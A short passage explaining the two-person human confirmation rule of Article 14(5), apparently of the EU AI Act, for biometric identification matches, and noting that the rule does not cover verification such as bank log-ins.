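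Under Article 14(5), two people must confirm even the highest-scoring match before anyone acts on it, so operators of the systems it covers can't reserve human review for borderline matches. The rule doesn't prevent this for verification, so a bank could send only its borderline log-ins to staff.
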